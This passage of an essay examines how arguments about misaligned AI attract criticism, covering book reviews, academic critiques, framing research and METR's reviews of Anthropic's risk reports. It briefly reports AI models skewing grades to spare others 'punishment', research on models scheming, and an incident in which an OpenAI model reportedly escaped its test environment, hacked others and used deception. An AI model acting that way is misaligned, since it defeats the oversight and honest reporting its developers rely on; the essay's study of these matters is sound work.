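Other responses do not fit any step. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites failed predictions of doom, including one by Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. It fairly adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf promises to discuss everything that annoyed him and the writer Adam Becker about the book. Becker had reviewed the book for *The Atlantic* in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

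The table shows that a popular book can draw objections to every step of an argument, and that even a hostile review may contain an objection worth answering. These six reviews are too few and too unrepresentative to show how common such objections were. Classifying a review as mainly argument or mainly mockery is also a matter of judgement.

The table also can't show that publicity recruited new critics. Collier says she worries about superintelligence, Piper had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years, and Kraus had worked at the Center for AI Policy. The book probably gave them a reason to write, but they already knew the subject. Much of the argument was old too. Collier notes that all five objections the book answers in one chapter already existed in 2008.

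Critics and defenders also disagreed about how strong a claim they were discussing. Gary Marcus objected that a takeover requires a long string of unlikely events, whose probabilities multiply to a very small number. Mowshowitz replied that an intelligent opponent would have backup plans, so one failure would not stop it. Multiplying probabilities is right for the four steps of the argument, but it would exaggerate the difficulty of a takeover for an AI that can try many routes to it.

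The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, faced a similar problem in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone defended the book by saying that even a 10% chance of ruin would be unacceptable. MacAskill answered that the book makes a much stronger claim, which was the one he had criticised.

One reviewer later reported evidence against his own objection. A 2026 note on the Changing Lanes review describes an experiment by Anthropic in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to the author's "punishment", but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer thought this might be an early sign of AI wanting things. Alternatively, the models might have learned from human writing that people try to spare others from punishment.

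### Academic critics

Philosophers have examined two of the steps more carefully than any reviewer. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that the slower parts of a system soon hold back progress in the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. For example, the computing power of chips has grown exponentially, while the strength of chess programs has grown roughly linearly.

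METR's estimate is some evidence against Thorstad, since AI appears to be speeding up AI research despite these obstacles. But he doubted that acceleration could last long enough to produce a vast gap, and a few months of faster progress cannot settle that. The wider argument may not depend on such a gap, because companies could reach superintelligence more slowly.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is about the third step. Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself, protect its goals and acquire resources. Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to protect its desires, as Bostrom had said, and also to leave less to chance and keep more options open.

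Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to a choice of three. If its liking for each room is random, its favourite will be behind the second door three times out of four, so it will usually choose the door that gives it more options. But Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources in agents with random desires, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. Defenders can reply that companies do not choose an AI's goals at random, but train it to succeed at long tasks, which may encourage it to preserve itself and acquire resources.

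Publicity contributed to both papers through Bostrom's book rather than through news coverage. The book had given philosophers a precise version of the argument to attack, and Thorstad and Gallow were answering it. Thorstad's paper was circulating in 2022, before the extinction statement. Gallow worked on his as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, so the organisation behind the statement also supported one of the best criticisms of the argument.

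The link to press coverage is clearest for *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Torben Swoboda and colleagues. They took up the topic because sceptical arguments had received extensive media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. They reconstructed three of these arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness rather than AI, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Only the last directly disputes a step in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument. In this case, publicity spread loosely stated objections, which specialists then turned into arguments that others could test.

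*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the evidence instead. Researchers had reported that AI models sometimes "scheme", meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Summerfield's team compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences, until recordings showed that he was often copying his teachers.

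The team thought that research on scheming risked repeating these mistakes, and recommended clearer theories, proper control conditions and more care with words such as "wants". The same advice applies to Anthropic's grading experiment. The team's criticism shows that some of the evidence for scheming was weaker than it seemed, but not that models cannot scheme.

These critics worked for a body that the British government created to study dangerous AI. The government announced the body's forerunner in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, so the statement did not prompt its creation. But public concern about AI was already growing that spring, and it was probably one reason the critics' work received funding.

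### "AI as Normal Technology"

Most critics attack a step in the argument without saying what they expect to happen instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a rival account in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. The essay was too long and detailed to have been written as a reply in that time, and they had been writing for years about exaggerated claims for AI. They and the *AI 2027* team later wrote a joint article about where they agreed.

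Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects likewise depend on how quickly organisations adopt it, and that laws, safety rules and habit will spread adoption over decades. That would give companies and governments time to limit what AI systems can do, monitor them and fix failures. The two dispute the third and fourth steps because they think even a misaligned system would have little power unless people gave it some.

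They also thought that automation would probably take over AI research gradually, without a single moment when AI began to improve itself. That is roughly what has happened so far, but faster than their comparison with electricity suggests. Lifland and colleagues consider an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, compared with 1.7 in November. An AI company can adopt its own products without waiting for regulators or redesigning a factory, so the usual obstacles to new technology are weakest in AI research, and the argument for rapid progress depends on fast adoption there. The essay's prediction of slow change in the rest of the economy could still be right.

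One of Collier's points is also already out of date. In 2025 she wrote that AI systems struggled to carry out long-term plans, but the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Kraus's objection to the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has held up better. He considered it implausible that, in a world with such capable systems, the company in the story would do no real safety testing and hardly anyone would suspect AI when things went wrong. By November 2026, METR was estimating Anthropic's progress from outside the company, and other forecasters were using METR's figures to argue for a pause.

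## How framing affects the objections an alignment argument draws

Some responses to the warning about misaligned AI ignore its reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of reasons people give for their views on AI risk, records one speaker who attributed talk of extinction to male anxiety about status. The number of such responses may depend on how strongly the author words the warning, whether it comes with a policy demand, and who presents it.

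Yale law professor Dan Kahan's work on vaccines and climate change is the best-known evidence that the way a factual question is presented can turn it into a matter of group loyalty.

### Two vaccines

In a 2013 article in *Science*, Kahan compared how Americans reacted to the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. Most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with little argument, and more than 90% of adolescents had received it while Americans were fighting over the HPV vaccine. By 2012, only about a third of adolescent girls had received all three doses of the HPV vaccine.

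Kahan blamed the way the HPV vaccine was launched. In 2006 its manufacturer, Merck, won fast-track approval for use in girls only, and it lobbied states to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. Parents had usually heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from a doctor, but many first heard about the HPV vaccine from political news.

The comparison between the two vaccines is weak because they differed in other ways. Most children get the hepatitis B vaccine as babies, while the HPV vaccine made parents of 11-year-olds think about sex. The HPV vaccine was also new and expensive. The damage was also not permanent, since about three quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine by 2023, although few states required it.

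Kahan and his colleagues tested the effect of messengers more directly in 2010, with 1,538 American adults. They first measured whether each person favoured hierarchy or equality, and individualism or community. Some people read no arguments about the HPV vaccine, some read arguments for and against it with no named author, and others read the same arguments attributed to fictional experts whose photographs and publications suggested their values.

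People who favoured hierarchy and individualism thought the vaccine riskier than others did even without reading anything, and the unsigned arguments widened the gap. The gap was widest when each expert took the side readers would expect, and it shrank when the experts took the opposite sides. The experts were invented, and the team measured opinions immediately after a single reading. The National Academies add that much of the American public may have allegiances too moderate for group values to affect them this way.

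### Numeracy and disagreement about climate change

In 2012 Kahan's team asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and to answer 22 questions on science and numeracy. The gap in ratings between people with opposing values was widest among the highest scorers. If people disagreed because they lacked knowledge, it should have been narrowest there. On average, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried (the correlations were −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy).

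Kahan's explanation was that skilled people use their skills to defend their group's position. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. If he is right, publicity about an already divisive subject could attract capable critics who then argue for their side.

The survey questioned each person only once, so it could not establish the cause. Numerate people may just remember more of what their trusted sources tell them. Kahan's team later ran an experiment in which people read a table of results about gun control, and the most numerate seemed the most biased by their politics. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested this again in a large, representative American sample and reported in 2023 no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

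The survey pattern has held up better than the explanation for it. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided over climate change and evolution, but hardly more divided over genetically modified food. Greater knowledge seems to accompany greater division mainly on subjects already tied to politics or religion.

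### Experiments on AI warnings

Recent studies of AI warnings measured people's beliefs or willingness to act but did not count their objections, so the studies are only indirect evidence about criticism.

A common complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe is that they distract from AI's immediate harms. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using news headlines about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People who saw headlines about catastrophe rated AI's capability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw no headlines.

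Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. In one experiment, people rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next, larger experiment did not replicate this result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect funding or regulators' attention. Critics who call such talk a distraction would have a stronger argument if they cited these possible effects instead of claiming that readers stop caring about present harms.

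*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

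| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. An hour with a persuasive speaker may therefore make people more confident before they know enough to object. But the audience chose to attend, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and only two experts changed their estimates.

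Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The team, who want to mobilise the public, argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most people will reject a message as stark as the book's title. Their survey did not test that explanation, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the classic effects of the theory behind it. Because people ranked the messages against each other, even the lowest-ranked theme could have persuaded some of them to act.

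Researchers could study objections directly by randomly assigning qualified readers to different versions of the same alignment argument. Judges who did not know which version each reader had seen would count the rigorous objections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of readers who make one, the study would need about 160 readers per version. That is a large number of specialists, but far fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

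### Party divisions over AI

Concern about AI has not divided Americans by party the way climate change has. In a July 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The parties differed slightly on a question closer to the alignment argument. In late 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

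Polls conflict on whether Democrats and Republicans differ over AI regulation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which two thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI. The parties barely differed on this, though they were 65 to 76 points apart on most other issues. But Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties differed on regulation. The Annenberg survey also found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans feared losing their jobs or hours to AI.

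Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) likewise describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies. If Kahan is right about the HPV vaccine, authors have the most to gain from choosing messengers carefully before people associate AI with one party. These polls all predate the argument over legislation in autumn 2026.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for a law on the most advanced AI. Its proposals include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology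 council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that startups, unlike large companies, can't afford.

Sacks had made the charge before. In August, Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win regulation. This is a motive attack and does not rebut the warning, because AI could escape human control whether or not Anthropic would profit from the rules.

The charge includes a legitimate concern about the policy. Sacks argued that the costs were fixed, so big companies could absorb them but businesses running many small custom models could not. Anyone can check that claim against a bill's text and the cost of complying with it. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a similar point about certification, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle.

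There is some evidence against the worry. Lawfare notes that Amodei has pointed to laws in California and New York whose provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute how much this helps them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that stopped states from going further and protected compliant companies from lawsuits.

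Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the conflict of interest without denying the risk. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks's motives are also open to question, because he comes from the Silicon Valley technology business, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted. Rejecting arguments because of their makers' interests would therefore mean rejecting both men's.

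### How strongly to state the conclusion

One argument for stating a risk bluntly is that people ignore hedged warnings. Scientists had published careful estimates of global warming for years before Hansen's confident testimony put it on the front pages. Another is that a bold claim is easier to refute. Almost no objection could refute "AI may pose serious risks", but a critic could refute "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by showing one likely way for people to survive.

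But defenders can retreat from near-certainty to a smaller claim, as they did in the exchange with MacAskill. Critics also need precise premises more than a confident conclusion. The *AI 2027* forecasters were unsure of the date, but they published their assumptions and code, so titotal could find specific faults.

Authors who admit uncertainty probably lose little trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, who read facts on subjects such as global warming with or without a statement of uncertainty. The statement reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it used words instead of a numerical range. None of the facts concerned human extinction, so the result may not carry over fully. It still supports writing "I put this at 20 to 60%, for these reasons" instead of "this could conceivably happen" or "this will happen".

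### Whether to attach a policy

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, complains that many critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treat three claims as one: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut down the development of superhuman AI. A reader could reject several of the arguments and still accept the title, or doubt the title but support a shutdown because even a modest chance of extinction might justify one.

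Kendiukhov goes too far in saying that the book's title would hold even if more than 95% of its specific arguments were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If critics showed that 19 of the dangers were imaginary, that chance would rise to 80%. The title would then be a poor prediction, although a 20% chance of extinction would still be a strong reason for drastic precautions.

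The policy proposed alongside a claim can also affect whether people accept the facts. In a small 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when it came with a free-market solution, compared with 22% when it came with government regulation. Roniger, who tested articles about AI risk on Americans, says that Republicans saw more risk than others but supported regulation less.

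Scientists do not necessarily lose credibility by recommending policies. *To debate or not debate?* (Morin, 2018) cites a 2017 study by John Kotcher and colleagues, which found that most kinds of advocacy did scientists little harm. Separating the risk claim from the policy is more useful for making objections easier to sort than for protecting credibility. If an author puts the technical argument in one document and the proposed law in another, a critic who thinks the law would hurt startups has less reason to attack the technical argument. The author should still say openly which law they support, since critics who discover it later may reasonably feel misled.

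### Who should present the argument

Warnings from the heads of AI companies may persuade only part of the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people rated messages as they listened. In July, a script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. They reported a sizable persuasive effect.

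The researchers also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits Kahan's finding that people judge an argument partly by who makes it. Critics can also examine the details of an incident, such as what instructions the model had and whether its test environment was secure, whereas they respond to a chief executive's alarm mostly with questions about the chief executive.

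The evidence therefore suggests that alignment arguments are best presented by people with no stake in an AI company, preferably from more than one political camp. Employees often know things outsiders do not, but they can publish their evidence and let independent researchers argue about what it means. Specialists may care less than the public about who presents an argument. For example, the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their model in response to a pseudonymous critic.

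## How the manner of release affects the criticism an alignment argument gets

Authors who have settled on the wording of an alignment argument still have to decide who sees it first, how much data to publish with it, and whether to pay anyone to criticize it. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these choices.

### Review before release

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He split the argument into six premises about events before 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

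| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
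| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. He posted a public draft in April 2021 and published written reviews, including the reviewers' own probabilities, about eight months later. The reviewers included Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote famous warnings, and David Thorstad, who later became an academic critic. They examined the argument before most of the public had heard of it. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

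The reviews did not produce agreement, but they showed readers which premise each reviewer rejected, which was often unclear in the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One drawback of the format is that multiplying many cautious guesses can make almost any conclusion look unlikely.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also asked more than 100 people for comments before release, but none of them caught the bug in the code. The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's critique as a reason the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. Mowshowitz did not see how the critique showed that.

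Cowen's side has a good argument about readers. Most people who saw the forecast will never read titotal's critique, and many probably took the long technical supplements as a sign that someone had checked them. A journal editor would have chosen reviewers independently of the authors and could have insisted on changes before anyone relied on the forecast.

But journal reviewers miss many errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to *BMJ* reviewers, who found fewer than three on average in the first paper. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would catch it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Reviewers also seldom run the code. Paying a programmer to spend a few days running the *AI 2027* model backwards would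 have been cheaper than a journal submission and more likely to expose the bug.

### Open data and code

Titotal could test the forecast's curves, and Jané could recalculate Haidt and Rausch's averages, because the data or code was public. Publishing data and code takes little effort if the authors plan for it from the start. It also makes objections easier to settle, because anyone can rerun the disputed calculation.

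Openness is sometimes dangerous in alignment research. A detailed account of how a model evaded monitoring could help criminals do the same, and later models may learn from it if it enters their training data. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because developers may accidentally train on the answers. In these cases authors can publish the method and overall results, and give the rest to a few critics who agree to keep it confidential.

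Companies also withhold material for commercial reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company should say which reason applies to each omission, because outsiders have good reason to accept secrecy about a security hole but less reason to accept it about a figure that would embarrass the company or help a competitor.

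### Registered reports

A journal reviews a registered report's question and methods before the researchers have results, and promises to publish whatever they find. This removes a common reason for leaving disappointing results unpublished, as the Minnesota diet trial's investigators did for years.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt a finding. But even among the 30 that tested new hypotheses, only half found support.

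Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the format may not account for the whole difference. It doesn't seem to produce duller or weaker work. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to judge registered reports and similar ordinary papers on 19 criteria, including rigour and importance, and the registered reports scored at least slightly better on all of them.

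The format suits alignment experiments because a researcher who fears misaligned AI may be disappointed by a well-behaved model, while the model's developer may be disappointed by a misaligned one. The main drawback is delay, since reviewing a plan can take months and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Researchers in a hurry can post a dated plan publicly without involving a journal, though then nobody has to check that they followed it. Neither approach helps with a purely conceptual argument such as Carlsmith's.

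### Paying for criticism

In 2022 the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk, held a contest for criticism of itself. The contest drew 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for her review of an influential forecast that based AI timelines on comparisons with the human brain. While the contest was still open, Mowshowitz complained that its rules favoured critics who accepted the movement's basic assumptions.

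One entry warned that the movement had a conflict of interest because it depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. The contest could not make anyone act on this warning. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed about ten weeks after the contest closed.

FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had announced a far larger prize in September 2022. It put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15% if AI matched human abilities by 2070. Unusually, it offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates, instead of rewarding good writing. But the fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed in November, and it never awarded the prizes. Any such prize needs outside judges, because a sponsor that decides whether its own estimates have changed can save money by refusing to change them.

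Open Philanthropy held a replacement contest, the AI Worldviews Contest, in 2023. It received 135 entries and gave $225,000 to six winners, most of whom argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many in the field believed. One winner, Quintin Pope, argued against the comparison between AI training and human evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares later used in their book. Another, Alex Bates, based his analysis on the premises of Carlsmith's earlier report, which were precise enough for a critic to work with.

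Open Philanthropy said its judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and it did not announce a change of strategy with the results. The contest produced detailed objections, but there is little public evidence that it changed Open Philanthropy's decisions.

These prizes were much larger than rewards for specific mistakes. The six winners of the 2023 contest received an average of $37,500 each, while titotal received $500. Titotal had not written the critique for the money, so $500 would not reliably buy another one. But a small reward is enough to show critics that the authors want to hear from them. Essay contests are better suited to broad questions that nobody can settle by finding a bug.

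### What opponents achieve together

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, found through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

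For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
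| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' views hardly moved towards each other, and many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes they did make. Rosenberg and colleagues thought misunderstanding was unlikely to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. But a reader of their online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first point on the worried group's own list of arguments, that survival requires many things to go right.

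The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups' median participants by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, whereas the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. An experiment might therefore persuade these sceptics, but a new theoretical paper is unlikely to.

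The project's 22 participants were chosen for their strong disagreement, so it cannot show how an ordinary specialist would react. It also took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and participants might give very different answers now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains their forecasts under aliases and the analysis code, so others can check what the groups believed then. The institute released its report in March 2024. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the last 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, about two and a half years after the discussions ended.

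The joint article by the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams was a smaller and quicker effort. In July 2025 several of them attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist in neither camp, wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

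Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecasters that nobody had solved alignment, that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that automating AI research in secret would be dangerous. Both sides also agreed that AI might soon match experts on most existing tests, but they disagreed about whether such an AI could do experts' jobs and about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to need slow feedback from the real world, while the forecasters expected automated research to overcome most obstacles.

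In the article's most useful concession, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their account would have failed or stopped being useful if, within ten years, companies built and deployed AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything. Few people who propose a broad theory say so clearly what would count against it.

Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. Both teams thought AI of that kind would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the forecasters gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

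### Outside reviewers with inside access

Much of the evidence about misaligned AI belongs to the companies that build it. Anthropic has responded by letting METR read private material and publish a judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed very low risk. Anthropic released METR's review and an internal review on the same day, so readers got the criticism with the claim, unlike readers of Sagan's *Parade* article.

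In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR published the review in two versions, before and after changes that it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see how the company responded to criticism.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk from misalignment was low. It divided the argument into eight numbered claims and listed its limitations, so critics could say exactly what they disputed. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviewed the assessment, and the report included that review. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version, partly to keep them out of AI training data.

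*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the private version for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

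That last finding shows the value of inside access, because no outsider could have discovered it from the public report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's account and called their review relatively lightweight.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

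*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how careful wording can hide information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

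Such terms also affect which judgements reach the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a company could have withdrawn without METR saying so. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, pointing out that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, which METR itself disclosed. Such ties matter more here than in most disputes because readers can't see the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement. The ties don't show that METR was wrong, and it has published findings that Anthropic cannot have welcomed. But the conclusions would be easier to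 trust if a second evaluator with no such ties worked from the same private evidence.

### When the danger may be near

The main objection to careful release is that it takes time. If AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, a warning still in journal review that year would come too late to help. Senator McGovern said something similar about dietary fat when he refused to wait for more research.

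A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a warning's value is proportional to the time left to act on it, a serious public mistake halves that value, and the chance of such a mistake without review is 40%. With 12 months left, the expected value without review is 12 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 9.6. A one-month review leaves 11 months, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a serious mistake to about 25% or less.

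| Time left | A one-month review is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 40% to below |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Never worthwhile |
| 12 months | 25% |
| 36 months | 35% |

On the same assumptions, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even with three years left. The objection is therefore strong against waiting for a journal but weak against a few weeks of review, unless the danger is very close. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much damage a public mistake does. People treated later revisions of Sagan's early estimates and of the date in the title of *AI 2027* as retreats, which suggests that the damage can be considerable.

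Authors can also avoid most of the delay by publishing a draft while a journal reviews it. Critics can work quickly when a claim matters to them. The scientists' reply to the US Energy Department's climate review took about five weeks, and titotal's critique of *AI 2027* came out within three months.

Urgency also depends on who needs to know. Software security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. An alignment researcher who finds dangerous behaviour in a model already in use could do the same, and should publish sooner if the company ignores a serious threat. The fixed date stops the company from delaying publication indefinitely. A general argument about superintelligence is rarely so urgent, because its main ideas have been public for about twenty years.

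### From draft to public statement

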